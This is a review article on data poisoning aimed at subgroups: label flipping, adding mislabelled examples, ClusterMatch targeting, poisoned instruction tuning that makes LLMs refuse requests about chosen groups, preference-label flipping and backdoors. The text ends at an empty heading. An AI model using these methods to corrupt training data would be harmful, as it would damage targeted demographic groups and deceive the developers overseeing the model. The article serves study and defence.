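# Data poisoning and model tampering aimed at subgroups: attacks, measurement and defences

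## How corrupted training data changes what a model learns

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning system's training data to make the trained system behave as the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known case to 2006. The attack targeted a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms, and its only aim was to make the program useless.

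*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes a much narrower attack, in which the attacker corrupts the data so that the model fails on one subgroup but works about as well as before on everything else. A subgroup here is a part of the data whose members share features or lie close together in a model's internal representation. It may be a demographic group, such as women over sixty, or have no social meaning, such as photographs of green cars. An attacker who can reach the model itself may get the same result by tampering with its parameters or training code.

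### Training, and the pull of a wrong label

Most of the systems covered here are trained by supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each with some features and a label. For a spam filter, the features describe an email and the label records whether it is spam or legitimate. The model turns the features into a probability for each possible label, and a loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit the recorded label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls towards zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over all the examples as small as possible, usually in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss on a batch of examples.

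Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is true. Logistic regression, about the simplest model of this type, makes the effect of a false one easy to compute. Write $y=1$ for legitimate mail and $y=0$ for spam, and let $p$ be the probability of "legitimate" that the model gives to an email with features $x$. One training step on that email, with step size $\eta$, moves the parameters by

$$\eta\,(y-p)\,x.$$

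Suppose the model already gives a legitimate email $p=0.99$. The step is $0.01\,\eta x$ with the correct label, but switching the label to spam makes it $-0.99\,\eta x$, which is 99 times as large and in the opposite direction. A wrong label therefore moves the model towards that label, and the effect is largest where the model was most confident in the correct answer. The step changes the weights in proportion to the mislabelled email's features, so it changes any other email's score in proportion to how much the two emails' features overlap. This is why damage can concentrate on a subgroup.

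*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies language models trained on human preferences, where each label records which of two answers a person preferred. If an attacker flips some of those labels, the training gradient equals the clean gradient plus one extra term for each flip. In the paper's setting, these extra terms don't depend on the model's current parameters, so each flip pushes the model in the same direction throughout training.

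Correct labels pull back, of course. Take an idealised subgroup of $n$ legitimate emails, so alike that the model must give them all the same $p$ and so unlike other mail that nothing else affects it. An attacker adds $m$ more emails of the same kind, with the label "spam". The total loss on the group is $-n\log p-m\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at

$$p=\frac{n}{n+m}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{m}{n}.$$

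The ratio $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate, the number of poisoned examples for each clean training example in the attacked subgroup. At $\alpha=0.5$ the model still favours "legitimate", with $p\approx0.67$. Above $\alpha=1$ it classifies the whole subgroup as spam. If the subgroup has 100 emails in a training set of a million, the attacker needs to add only a little over 100 poisoned emails, about 0.01% of the data. Real models, however, share parameters across all examples, so correct labels on similar mail outside the subgroup help to limit the poison's effect, and some of the damage spreads to that similar mail.

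### Where labels come from

Developers of large systems write few of their labels themselves. Many buy them from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform, and it is getting harder to know whether a crowdworker's answers are their own. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers rely on language models when a task asks them to produce text. Choosing a label is a different task, but models can influence that too. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a language model's suggestions had a strong tendency to adopt them, and the mix of labels shifted towards the model's own. The experiment involved no attacker, but anyone who controlled the suggesting model would have influenced the labels.

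Other labels come from users, who report spam, rate films or click a thumbs-up. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user with an ordinary account could change what a feedback-trained language model told everyone, using only prompts, upvotes and downvotes. The attack could even plant false financial news. A third source is records, such as a lender's files on who repaid or an antivirus product's verdicts on which programs are malicious. Corrupting these records may require an insider or someone who has broken in.

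Outsiders have easier ways to corrupt training data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish attackers who leave corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect from those who send it directly to a system that gathers data, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, as Jagielski and colleagues note, so a handful of accounts could have added a page to the data. In federated learning, where many devices train one model together and send updates to a central server, each participant fully controls the data and labels on their own device.

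Few attacks on working systems have been documented. Vassilev and colleagues list three: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016; mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and a campaign against VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. Bursztein, who then led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that the most common poisoning his team saw was "model skewing", in which attackers feed a classifier data that moves its boundary between good and bad in their favour. The VirusTotal case comes closest to a subgroup attack, because the service began to misclassify one ransomware family after someone submitted many similar but not identical samples from it.

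### What the attacker can change

An attacker with write access to the stored labels can flip them, replacing correct labels with wrong ones and leaving the features unchanged. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), for instance, changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car" in the training data of a vehicle classifier. Each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one. In the idealised email group above, an attacker therefore needs to flip just over $n/2$ labels to change the model's prediction, compared with adding more than $n$ examples.

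Adding mislabelled examples requires less access than flipping existing labels. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues cannot change the existing data and only puts new examples, with labels of their own choosing, where the developer will collect them. Flipping and adding are both label poisoning, which is data poisoning that uses wrong labels. If someone else will label the attacker's examples, the attacker has to alter the features instead, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

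The third power is control over the model or the way it trains. Vassilev and colleagues include here directly editing a model's parameters and changing the learning algorithm's source code, even its random number generator. *(A)iSpy* (2026) hides malicious code in the training infrastructure that flips one subgroup's labels only during the last two epochs (full passes through the training data). An inspection of the stored dataset would presumably find nothing wrong. Because cleaning the data does not prevent model tampering, it makes sense to treat such tampering as a separate threat, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

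### What the attacker wants

The crudest attacks, called availability attacks, aim to lower accuracy everywhere. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early example in which the attacker fills messages labelled as spam with words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter starts to block ordinary correspondence. Such attacks tend to require a lot of corrupted data, often 10 or 20 per cent of the training set in earlier cases, and the developer can usually see the fall in accuracy on a standard test.

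At the other extreme, a targeted attack tries to make a model misclassify one or a few specific inputs. For example, it might make a speech recogniser misclassify one particular digit when one particular person says it. The attacker has to know the exact inputs in advance, and the harm is limited to those inputs.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses different measures of success for backdoors and label flipping. It studies models that read a table of labelled rows at the moment of use instead of training on it. In the label-flipping attack, the attacker labels malicious rows "benign" but leaves their features unchanged, and the measure is the loss of accuracy on ordinary test data. In the backdoor attack, the attacker also sets a few features of selected rows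 to an extreme value, and the measure is how many malicious rows pass as benign once the same value appears in them. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model.

An attack on a subgroup falls between a targeted attack and an availability attack. Jagielski and colleagues define this precisely with a filter function $\mathcal F$, which returns 1 for inputs in the subgroup and 0 for all others. The attack is targeted if the filter selects a single input, and it is an availability attack if the filter selects every input. A subgroup attack uses a filter between these extremes, such as one that selects all legitimate email written in Portuguese. The attack needs no trigger, so a poisoned spam classifier can send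 ordinary Portuguese emails to the spam folder even if the attacker has never seen them.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture (the structure of the model), and black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing. Grey-box attacks fall in between. The white-box case is often unrealistic, but it tests a defence against the worst case.

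Jagielski and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who knows the victim's loss function and model architecture, but not the training examples or trained parameters. The attacker also has the computing power to train a comparable model and a separate dataset drawn from the same distribution as the victim's. A later experiment drops the assumption about architecture. The similar data matters more, because the attacker uses it both to find a subgroup and to make the poisoned examples. Assuming access to such data is fair for images or film reviews, given how many public datasets exist, but seems less safe for a hospital's records.

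Sources disagree about how to classify label flipping. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls it typically white-box because the attacker needs direct access to the labels, while Vassilev and colleagues call it a simple black-box strategy. Separating control over the data from knowledge of the model resolves the disagreement, since a clerk who can edit a label column has substantial control over the data but may know nothing about the model.

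### Target damage and collateral damage

A subgroup attack succeeds if it does a lot of harm inside the subgroup and little outside it. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poisoned examples and $A$ the training procedure. Then $f=A(D)$ is the clean model, and $g=A(D\cup D_p)$ is the model that the same procedure yields once the attacker has added the poison. Target damage is the rise in error on members of the subgroup, and collateral damage is the rise in error on everything else. In slightly different notation, Jagielski and colleagues define them as

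$$\text{Target}=\Pr[\,g(x)\neq y\mid\mathcal F(x)=1\,]-\Pr[\,f(x)\neq y\mid\mathcal F(x)=1\,],$$

$$\text{Collateral}=\Pr[\,g(x)\neq y\mid\mathcal F(x)=0\,]-\Pr[\,f(x)\neq y\mid\mathcal F(x)=0\,].$$

Here $\Pr$ is the probability when an input $x$ and its correct label $y$ are drawn at random from the data distribution, and the condition after the bar limits the draw to inputs inside or outside the subgroup. Each formula is the poisoned model's error rate minus the clean model's. The subtraction matters because many models perform badly on some groups even without an attack. For an attacker who flips labels or tampers with training, the corrupted model replaces $g$ in the formulas.

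Researchers estimate both quantities on test examples that neither the model nor the attacker has seen. Suppose an attacker adds 80 Portuguese emails with the wrong label to the spam filter's training data. On 200 new Portuguese emails, the clean filter makes 10 mistakes and the poisoned filter makes 90, so the target damage is $0.45-0.05=0.40$. On 9,800 other new emails, mistakes rise from 490 to 539, so the collateral damage is 0.005. Accuracy over all 10,000 emails falls by only about 1.3 percentage points. If the filter had only memorised the 80 poisoned emails, it would get those wrong if they came up again, but it would still make 10 mistakes on the 200 new Portuguese emails, and the target damage would be zero.

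Jagielski and colleagues keep the victim's training data, the attacker's data and the test data separate in their experiments, which is a stricter test than some earlier work applied. They point to an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on pictures of green cars, which succeeded on a chosen set of images but was not tested on green cars held back from the attack.

Papers that report an "attack success rate" measure something slightly different. In *(A)iSpy* it is the share of the subgroup that the model assigns to the label the attacker wanted, without subtracting the mistakes a clean model would have made. If all 200 of those Portuguese emails were legitimate, the success rate would be 0.45, while the target damage is 0.40. The gap is larger for subgroups on which the clean model made more mistakes.

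## Adding mislabelled examples to make a model fail on one subgroup

In the attack of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker divides a dataset of their own into subgroups, picks one, and adds examples from it to the victim's training data, all with the same wrong label. The outcome depends much more on the choice of subgroup than on adding the examples, which is easy. A model can fail on some subgroups alone, but on others it can't fail without also failing on similar cases outside the subgroup.

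### Two ways to find a subgroup

The simplest way to define a subgroup is by recorded attributes, which Jagielski and colleagues call FeatureMatch. The attacker chooses values for some attributes, such as race, sex and education level, and selects every example with exactly those values. A census table already has columns for these attributes, but for photographs the attacker has to find or write annotations, such as the colour of each car or the age of each face. The attacker uses the annotations only to decide which examples to mislabel, so the victim's model doesn't need them as input.

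ClusterMatch, the second method, needs no annotations. The attacker trains a neural network on their own data and records what one of its inner layers computes for each example. The layer's output is a list of numbers, and images that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The attacker shortens each list, for instance to 10 numbers, by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most. K-means clustering then sorts the examples into $k$ groups. It places $k$ centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. If $h(x)$ is the shortened list for an input $x$ and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the final centres, the filter function for cluster $t$ is

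$$\mathcal F(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mu_t \text{ is the nearest centre to } h(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The same rule tells the attacker which cluster a new example belongs to.

Clusters have no names and only roughly match categories a person would recognise. Among photographs of faces, one cluster contained mostly older white men. Another contained mostly men with beards or darker skin, and possibly some white men in poor light. ClusterMatch therefore suits an attacker who doesn't mind which subgroup is harmed, or who will look through the clusters for one that fits their purpose. An attacker with a particular group in mind would probably start with FeatureMatch.

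The damage also depends on which layer's output is used to define the subgroups. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues clustered the raw images and then the output of successive layers of a small network. The five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 18.7 percentage points of accuracy with clusters from the raw images and 32.7 with clusters from the last layer. The loss grew through the layers in between, apart from a small dip. The network's grouping of similar images is most developed in the last layer, so a poisoned example has the most influence on its neighbours there.

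### Separability and collateral damage

Suppose a classifier divides two classes with a straight line. A small tilt of the line can misclassify a group of points at the outer edge of its class while changing almost nothing else. If the group sits in the middle of its class, any line that misclassifies it also misclassifies many of its neighbours. Jagielski and colleagues draw this contrast in a 2019 workshop version of their paper. The neighbours' correct labels also counteract the poisoning during training. Poor separability therefore raises the collateral damage and lowers the target damage. A neural network can draw curved boundaries, so it can isolate groups that a straight line can't, but the same reasoning applies to groups that overlap heavily with others.

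Groups defined by recorded attributes often overlap. Two women with the same race and education may differ in age, occupation and working hours, and each may resemble people outside the group more than she resembles the other. Clustering groups similar examples together, so clusters are compact, at least in the attacker's network.

The evidence for this explanation is good on whether compactness makes a subgroup easier to damage, but weaker on whether it protects everyone else. The workshop paper compared the two methods on census data. With as many poisoned examples as clean members of the subgroup, the worst-hit cluster lost 66.7 points of accuracy, compared with 24.4 for the worst-hit attribute group. But collateral damage was also higher for the cluster, reaching 3.1 points across the poisoning rates tested, compared with 0.9 for the attribute group.

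An experiment in the full paper supports the idea that poison spreads between examples that a network represents similarly. Jagielski and colleagues used Witches' Brew, an earlier attack by Geiping and colleagues that optimises poisoned training images so that the model misclassifies a fixed list of test images. They ran the same attack on 30 CIFAR-10 target images at a time. It succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, and on 7.2 per cent when they were random images of one class.

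### Picking the subgroup and adding the poison

An attacker who wants to harm a specific group already has a target, but other attackers can look for the most vulnerable subgroup. For example, someone who wants to disrupt a self-driving car's recognition of street signs could cluster images of signs and attack whichever cluster seems easiest to corrupt.

The attacker then draws examples of the chosen subgroup from their own data and gives them all the wrong label with the highest loss, which is the label the model considers least likely for that subgroup. When there are more than two classes, using a single wrong label presumably works better than using a mixture, since different labels would train the model towards different predictions. Optimised versions of the attack also change the pixels of the added images.

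The attack adds few examples. If a subgroup has 40 clean members in a training set of 20,000, a poisoning rate of 1 means adding 40 examples, or 0.2 per cent of the data, and a rate of 2 means adding 80. The attacker's own data may not contain 80 members of the subgroup, in which case the 2019 experiments used the same examples more than once.

In this example, if the developer tests accuracy on 10,000 cases with the same mix, 20 of them will belong to the subgroup. A target damage of 0.5 adds 10 mistakes, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A collateral damage of only 0.01 adds about 100 mistakes among the other 9,980 cases. So whether the developer notices anything depends mostly on the collateral damage, even when it is much smaller than the target damage.

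### Results on four datasets

Jagielski and colleagues tried the attack on four tasks, with separate data for the victim, the attacker and the final test. For the clustering attacks they used $k=100$ clusters, having found little difference between values from 50 to 400. The tasks were:

- **UCI Adult**: predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- **UTKFace**: classifying faces by gender, with 7,000 photographs each for victim and attacker.
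- **CIFAR-10**: recognising objects, with 25,000 images each.
- **IMDB**: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, with 12,500 reviews each.

On Adult, the victim model was a very small neural network. The other three tasks each had a small and a large model. For faces, both were VGG-16, an image network pretrained on a large general collection of images. The small version had only its last layer retrained, about 8,000 parameters, while the large version had all 134 million retrained. The film-review models both used the language network BERT and differed in a similar way. For CIFAR-10, the small model was a convolutional network trained from scratch, and the large one was VGG-16 with every layer retrained.

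The table gives the average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters at three poisoning rates, and their average collateral damage at a rate of 1. Damage is in percentage points.

| Task and model | Clean accuracy | Target damage, $\alpha=0.5$ | Target damage, $\alpha=1$ | Target damage, $\alpha=2$ | Collateral damage, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.7% | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
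| UTKFace, small | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, large | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDB, small | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.29 |
| IMDB, large | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.53 |

The most severe results in the full paper came from the large CIFAR-10 model, where the error of the worst-hit cluster rose by 73.8 points at a poisoning rate of 1 and by 74.2 points at a rate of 2. The paper's introduction reports an error of 74 per cent from only 126 added images, but its results table lists an average subgroup size of 144 for this model. The paper gives 126.8 as the size for the small CIFAR-10 model, where the worst cluster's error rose by only 34.8 points at a rate of 1. The better figure for the large model at that rate is therefore about 144 added images,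 or 0.6 per cent of the victim's data, though this is approximate because the table averages sizes over the three poisoning rates. For Adult, the paper reports 66.7 points of damage at a rate of 2 "with 48 poisoned points", but 48 is the size of the subgroup, so the attacker would have added about 96.

In the idealised subgroup of identical emails, poison changed no predictions at rates below 1 and all of them at rates above 1. Real subgroups respond more gradually. The large CIFAR-10 model already suffered heavy damage at a rate of 0.5, and no subgroup in the study fell to zero accuracy even at 2. This makes sense because some members of a real subgroup lie close to the added examples or near the edge of their class, while others get more support from correctly labelled examples elsewhere.

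The attack is easier to notice in some cases than in others. For the large face model, a cluster with 38 training images would have about 33 members in the test set of 6,054. A 38.5-point drop in accuracy inside the cluster would then mean about 13 extra mistakes, and a 2.9-point drop outside it would mean about 175. Overall accuracy would fall from 96.3 to about 93 per cent, which a developer who compares each new model with the previous one might well notice. The attack on film reviews was much less visible. For the small review model, accuracy outside the subgroup rose slightly, which suggests that retraining alone can change accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

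The attack usually did more damage to larger models. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a large model may learn boundaries specific to each subgroup, so it can be wrong about one group without changing its answers elsewhere. But the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the small face and review models had most of their parameters frozen, and the small CIFAR-10 model had a different design and no pretraining. *(A)iSpy* reports that cluster-based label flipping also achieved high success with negligible collateral damage on ViT-Base, a newer type of image network, although its attacker had the further advantage of running code inside the training process.

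All these figures describe the subgroups that turned out worst. On CIFAR-10 with the large model, average damage at a rate of 1 was 73.8 points for the single worst cluster but 51.8 for the worst ten, so an attacker who must choose a cluster in advance should expect less damage than the highest figure. When a study measures damage on many small groups and reports the highest values, some of those values are high partly by chance. In the most extreme result in the 2019 paper, adding 78 examples reduced accuracy on a cluster of 47 people from 100 per cent to 7.74 per cent. That cluster was one of 31 candidates, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

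### Attacks on demographic groups

FeatureMatch lets the attacker choose whom to harm. On the Adult dataset, Jagielski and colleagues formed groups from every combination of education, race and gender, and kept those with 10 to 100 members. At a poisoning rate of 2, the model's accuracy for Black women who had graduated from high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent. Accuracy for the five worst-hit groups fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points, about half the loss for clusters at the same rate.

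More poison didn't always do more harm. The damage to the worst-hit Adult group was 46.7 points at a poisoning rate of 1 but only 25.0 at a rate of 2. Jagielski and colleagues attributed this to the irregular loss surface of neural networks, because damage always grew with the amount of poison in their experiments with convex losses, which have no separate local minima for training to settle in. The small size of the groups may also have contributed.

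On UTKFace, the subgroups combined race with four age bands. Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 were the easiest group to attack. Accuracy on this group fell from 100 to 60 per cent, while accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. The larger drop should be treated with caution because it was exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates. This would happen if the test set had only a handful of photographs from the group and the model got two out of every five wrong. The attack is still informative because the small face model received only pixels, with no separate data on race or age. It must have represented something close to these attributes anyway, or poison aimed at them would have had little effect.

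Target damage counts mistakes whether they help or hurt the people affected. In the 2019 experiments, five of the six most vulnerable attribute groups were white men with little education, and the poisoned model overestimated their incomes. The sixth was highly educated white women, whose incomes it underestimated. If a lender used these predictions to decide on loans, the attack would probably help the men and hurt the women, though target damage would be high for both.

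### When the attacker doesn't know the architecture

ClusterMatch works best when the attacker's network resembles the victim's, because the clusters match the way the victim's model groups its inputs. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked the large CIFAR-10 model with clusters from a different network, ResNet-50. Most of the clusters they report on lost 15 to 16 points, with at most 2 points of collateral damage. When the clusters came from the victim's own architecture, the five worst-hit clusters lost 61.6 points on average at a poisoning rate of 1.

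An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can therefore still do harm, but apparently only about a quarter as much. Oddly, using four times as much poison made almost no difference. Average damage to the five worst clusters was 15.9 points at a rate of 0.5, 15.7 at 1 and 16.1 at 2, whereas doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 in the matched experiment had doubled the damage. One pair of architectures on one dataset is too little evidence to say how well the attack transfers in general.

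FeatureMatch avoids the problem because it chooses people by their recorded attributes, which requires no network. However, attacks on groups chosen this way tend to do less damage.

### Corrupted instructions in language models

Instruction tuning helps turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with good answers. The answer serves as the label, so an attacker can add requests about one group or topic and pair them with bad answers. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the resulting harm can stay largely within that group or topic, at least under favourable conditions.

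The most direct evidence comes from *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), in which four models were trained to refuse harmless requests about men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers. Of the 10,000 training examples for each target, 1,200 came from the refusal data, 8,500 were ordinary instructions and 300 were safety examples. Each model's average refusal rate across the targets was between 87.75 and 90.5 per cent, compared with only about 2 per cent for requests on other topics. With 2 per cent poisoned data, one of the models, Llama2-7B, still refused 68 per cent of targeted requests.

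Part of the explanation is that the attackers also supplied good answers. They took the refused requests about men, replaced "male" with "female" or "non-binary", and paired each new version with a helpful reply. The model could then learn that the refusal depended on the group and not on the question, which in effect made the subgroup more separable. An attack on a narrower target needed less data. When the attackers targeted only questions about the Democratic Party on a subject such as healthcare policy, 0.2 per cent of the training data was enough for a refusal rate of 73 per cent.

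Al Mamun and colleagues then tested applications built on the poisoned models. They took a model with 1 per cent of poisoned data, trained it further on 10,000 doctor-patient exchanges, and gave it 100 medical questions from patients described as South Asian. It refused 23 per cent of them, but very few of the same questions when the patients were described as having another ethnicity. A CV-screening system, also with 1 per cent of poisoned data, rejected 27 per cent of suitable Stanford graduates but only 2 per cent of the same CVs with another university's name. The attack was less selective in a test covering nine other uses, where refusals reached 40 per cent for the target group and stayed below 10 per cent for an unrelated ethnicity.

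These are harms to a subgroup in the full sense, but the attacker had more power than the one in Jagielski and colleagues. Al Mamun and colleagues assume an attacker who trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises a model, and uploads it for others to use. This attacker controls all of the adapter's training data and can train for as long as they like (100 passes through the data in the main experiment). In the medical and CV tests, the text also stated the patient's ethnicity or the graduate's university. Those tests therefore don't show that the attack can harm people whom the model has to recognise from indirect clues.

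In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's instruction data. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and tested 12 models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model insert a chosen word or type of word, such as a year or a country, when it wrote a poem or story. Averaged over all versions of the attack on poem writing, the models did so in 38.8 per cent of the targeted outputs, and 11 of the 12 exceeded 70 per cent under the most effective version. The inserted words appeared in 0.47 per cent of outputs on other tasks, and general test scores changed by about one point.

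Ten poisoned examples in a thousand is less alarming than it sounds, because the clean data in this set-up contains no examples of the targeted task, and so no correct answers to counteract the poison. The poisoning rate within the subgroup is undefined, since it divides by the number of clean members, which is zero. A developer whose data already included many good poems would be harder to attack, and we would need to know how much harder to compare this result with the image and census experiments. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also keeps targeted and clean tasks apart. The payload in *PoisonForge* is also mild. A stray country name in a poem shows that an effect can stay within one task, but it harms no group of people.

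Earlier work supports this but doesn't settle it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) examined 65 papers and found four that used instruction tuning to attack a concept. One linked James Bond or Joe Biden with positive sentiment. In another, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to shift a model's politics, and the slant spread beyond the training examples. This spread helps an attacker who wants to affect a whole topic, but it is a drawback if the model has to look normal on everything else.

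*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on harmful material from single domains. After this training, the models also gave bad answers on unrelated subjects, at a rate of 27.7 per cent in one test. The researchers traced the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before the harmful training. When they blocked those directions throughout training, the rate fell to zero. They also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased the general harm.

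*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found a much narrower effect. Training on data about privacy, safety or gender equality made models behave worse mainly in the same area. The notable exception was a model whose privacy behaviour got worse after safety training. But the training data consisted of examples of good behaviour, so the study shows that harm can stay local, not that an attacker can deliberately confine it to a chosen area.

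These results probably differ partly because the bad behaviours differ. An aligned model can already refuse requests, so Al Mamun and colleagues only had to change when it refused, using thousands of good answers to limit the change. Training on harmful advice about one subject may instead make the model more harmful in general. This is a conjecture, because no experiment here compares the two under the same conditions.

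### Corrupted preference labels

The evidence is weaker for preference labels, which record the answer a person preferred out of two. It shows that corrupting these labels can cause general harm and plant particular false claims, but not that the harm can be confined to one group of people.

The feedback attack of Hillel and colleagues comes closest to a confined effect. To find out how much such training could change, they first used direct access to the data to make 10 per cent of 2,000 feedback examples favour false claims, including invented facts about a fictional animal. The model then chose the false answer in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open ones. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. So feedback labels can change what a model says about one subject while leaving its general ability almost unchanged.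 But a general test contains few questions close to the planted claim, where spillover would be most likely.

The attack in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) comes closer to targeting a subgroup in its choice of data. A malicious training platform uses a classifier to find preference pairs involving hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age, and swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of them. It then trains a reward model, which scores answers and guides the language model's later training. When every targeted pair was swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell from 65.74 to 59.08 per cent in one version and from 66.65 to 63.36 per cent in another. Entezami and Naseh conclude that the attack steers models towards bad behaviour within the targeted domain, but a single accuracy figure for each reward model isn't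 enough to tell whether the errors were confined to that domain. The targeted data also combines six kinds of hate speech, so even an attack confined to it would not single out one group.

Most other work on preference labels examines how little data an attacker must corrupt to steer the model as a whole. *SAFER* (2025) cites one attack that flips 0.3 per cent of the labels and another that plants a backdoor by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of flips needed to produce a given change. Large preference datasets contain many comparisons that push the reward model in overlapping directions, so an attacker can often replace one set of flips with a smaller set that has the same effect. Adding false comparisons may be less efficient than flipping existing ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization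 under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them.

A technical difference also makes it harder here than in a classifier to guarantee that the effect stays within one subgroup. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* explains that flipped labels shift the training of a reward model predictably, but the language model learns from the reward model in a separate stage. The effect on the language model's final behaviour depends on the training algorithm and on how strongly that algorithm holds the model to its earlier behaviour. An attacker might precisely corrupt the reward for answers about one group and still not know how the finished model will treat that group or anyone else.

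## Choosing the most damaging labels and examples

In the basic attack of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker chooses the subgroup and the wrong label carefully but draws the poisoned examples from the subgroup at random. An attacker who can corrupt only a limited number of examples can often do much more damage by choosing them well. Finding the most damaging set is almost never feasible, so researchers use approximations, some of which work only on simple models.

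### Random flipping

The obvious baseline is to flip labels at random across the whole training set. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tried this in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using two collections of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They gave random wrong labels to 5, 10 or 20 per cent of 8,000 training images, then trained three standard classifiers. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression on the digits fell from 90 to 83 per cent. Another linear classifier lost up to 6.6 percentage points on the clothing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, always lost less than one point.

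Like other availability attacks, assigning wrong labels at random takes a lot of corrupted data and noticeably lowers overall accuracy. The wrong labels also partly cancel out, because they pull the model in different directions.

Flipping labels in only one direction avoids that problem but can still do little damage. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, where the attacker relabels only malicious rows, two models that detect network attacks still classified more than 99 per cent of test rows correctly at 10 per cent corruption. At 20 per cent, TabPFN-2.5 stayed at 98.9 per cent while TabICL fell to 88.2 per cent, with large differences between runs. A model that tolerates these flips may still be vulnerable to well-chosen ones.

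### Two nested optimisations

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote the attacker's choice as one optimisation problem inside another. Let $z_i=1$ if the attacker flips the label of training example $i$, and $z_i=0$ otherwise. Each flip has a cost $c_i$, which might reflect the risk of discovery, and the attacker has a total budget $C$. In slightly simplified form, the problem is

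$$\max_{z}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta(z))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(z)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i(z)),\qquad \sum_i c_i z_i\le C.$$

Here $y_i(z)$ is the label of example $i$ after the flips, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\theta(z)$ denotes the parameters the victim ends up with. The victim solves the inner problem by training as usual, while the attacker solves the outer problem by choosing flips that give the trained model a high loss $L_{\text{attack}}$ on some set of test cases. Xiao and colleagues used all test cases. To attack a subgroup, the attacker would measure the loss only on its members, perhaps with a penalty for damage elsewhere. An attacker who adds examples faces much the same problem, but chooses the features and labels of the new examples instead of flips.

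An attacker who wants to flip 20 of 300 labels has more than $7\times10^{30}$ sets to choose from, and has to retrain the model to measure the damage each one does. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on a problem of this size and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation. Ranking the labels by how the current model treats them doesn't solve the problem either, because each flip can move the model's decision boundary and so change how much damage all the other flips would do.

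### Early attacks on support vector machines

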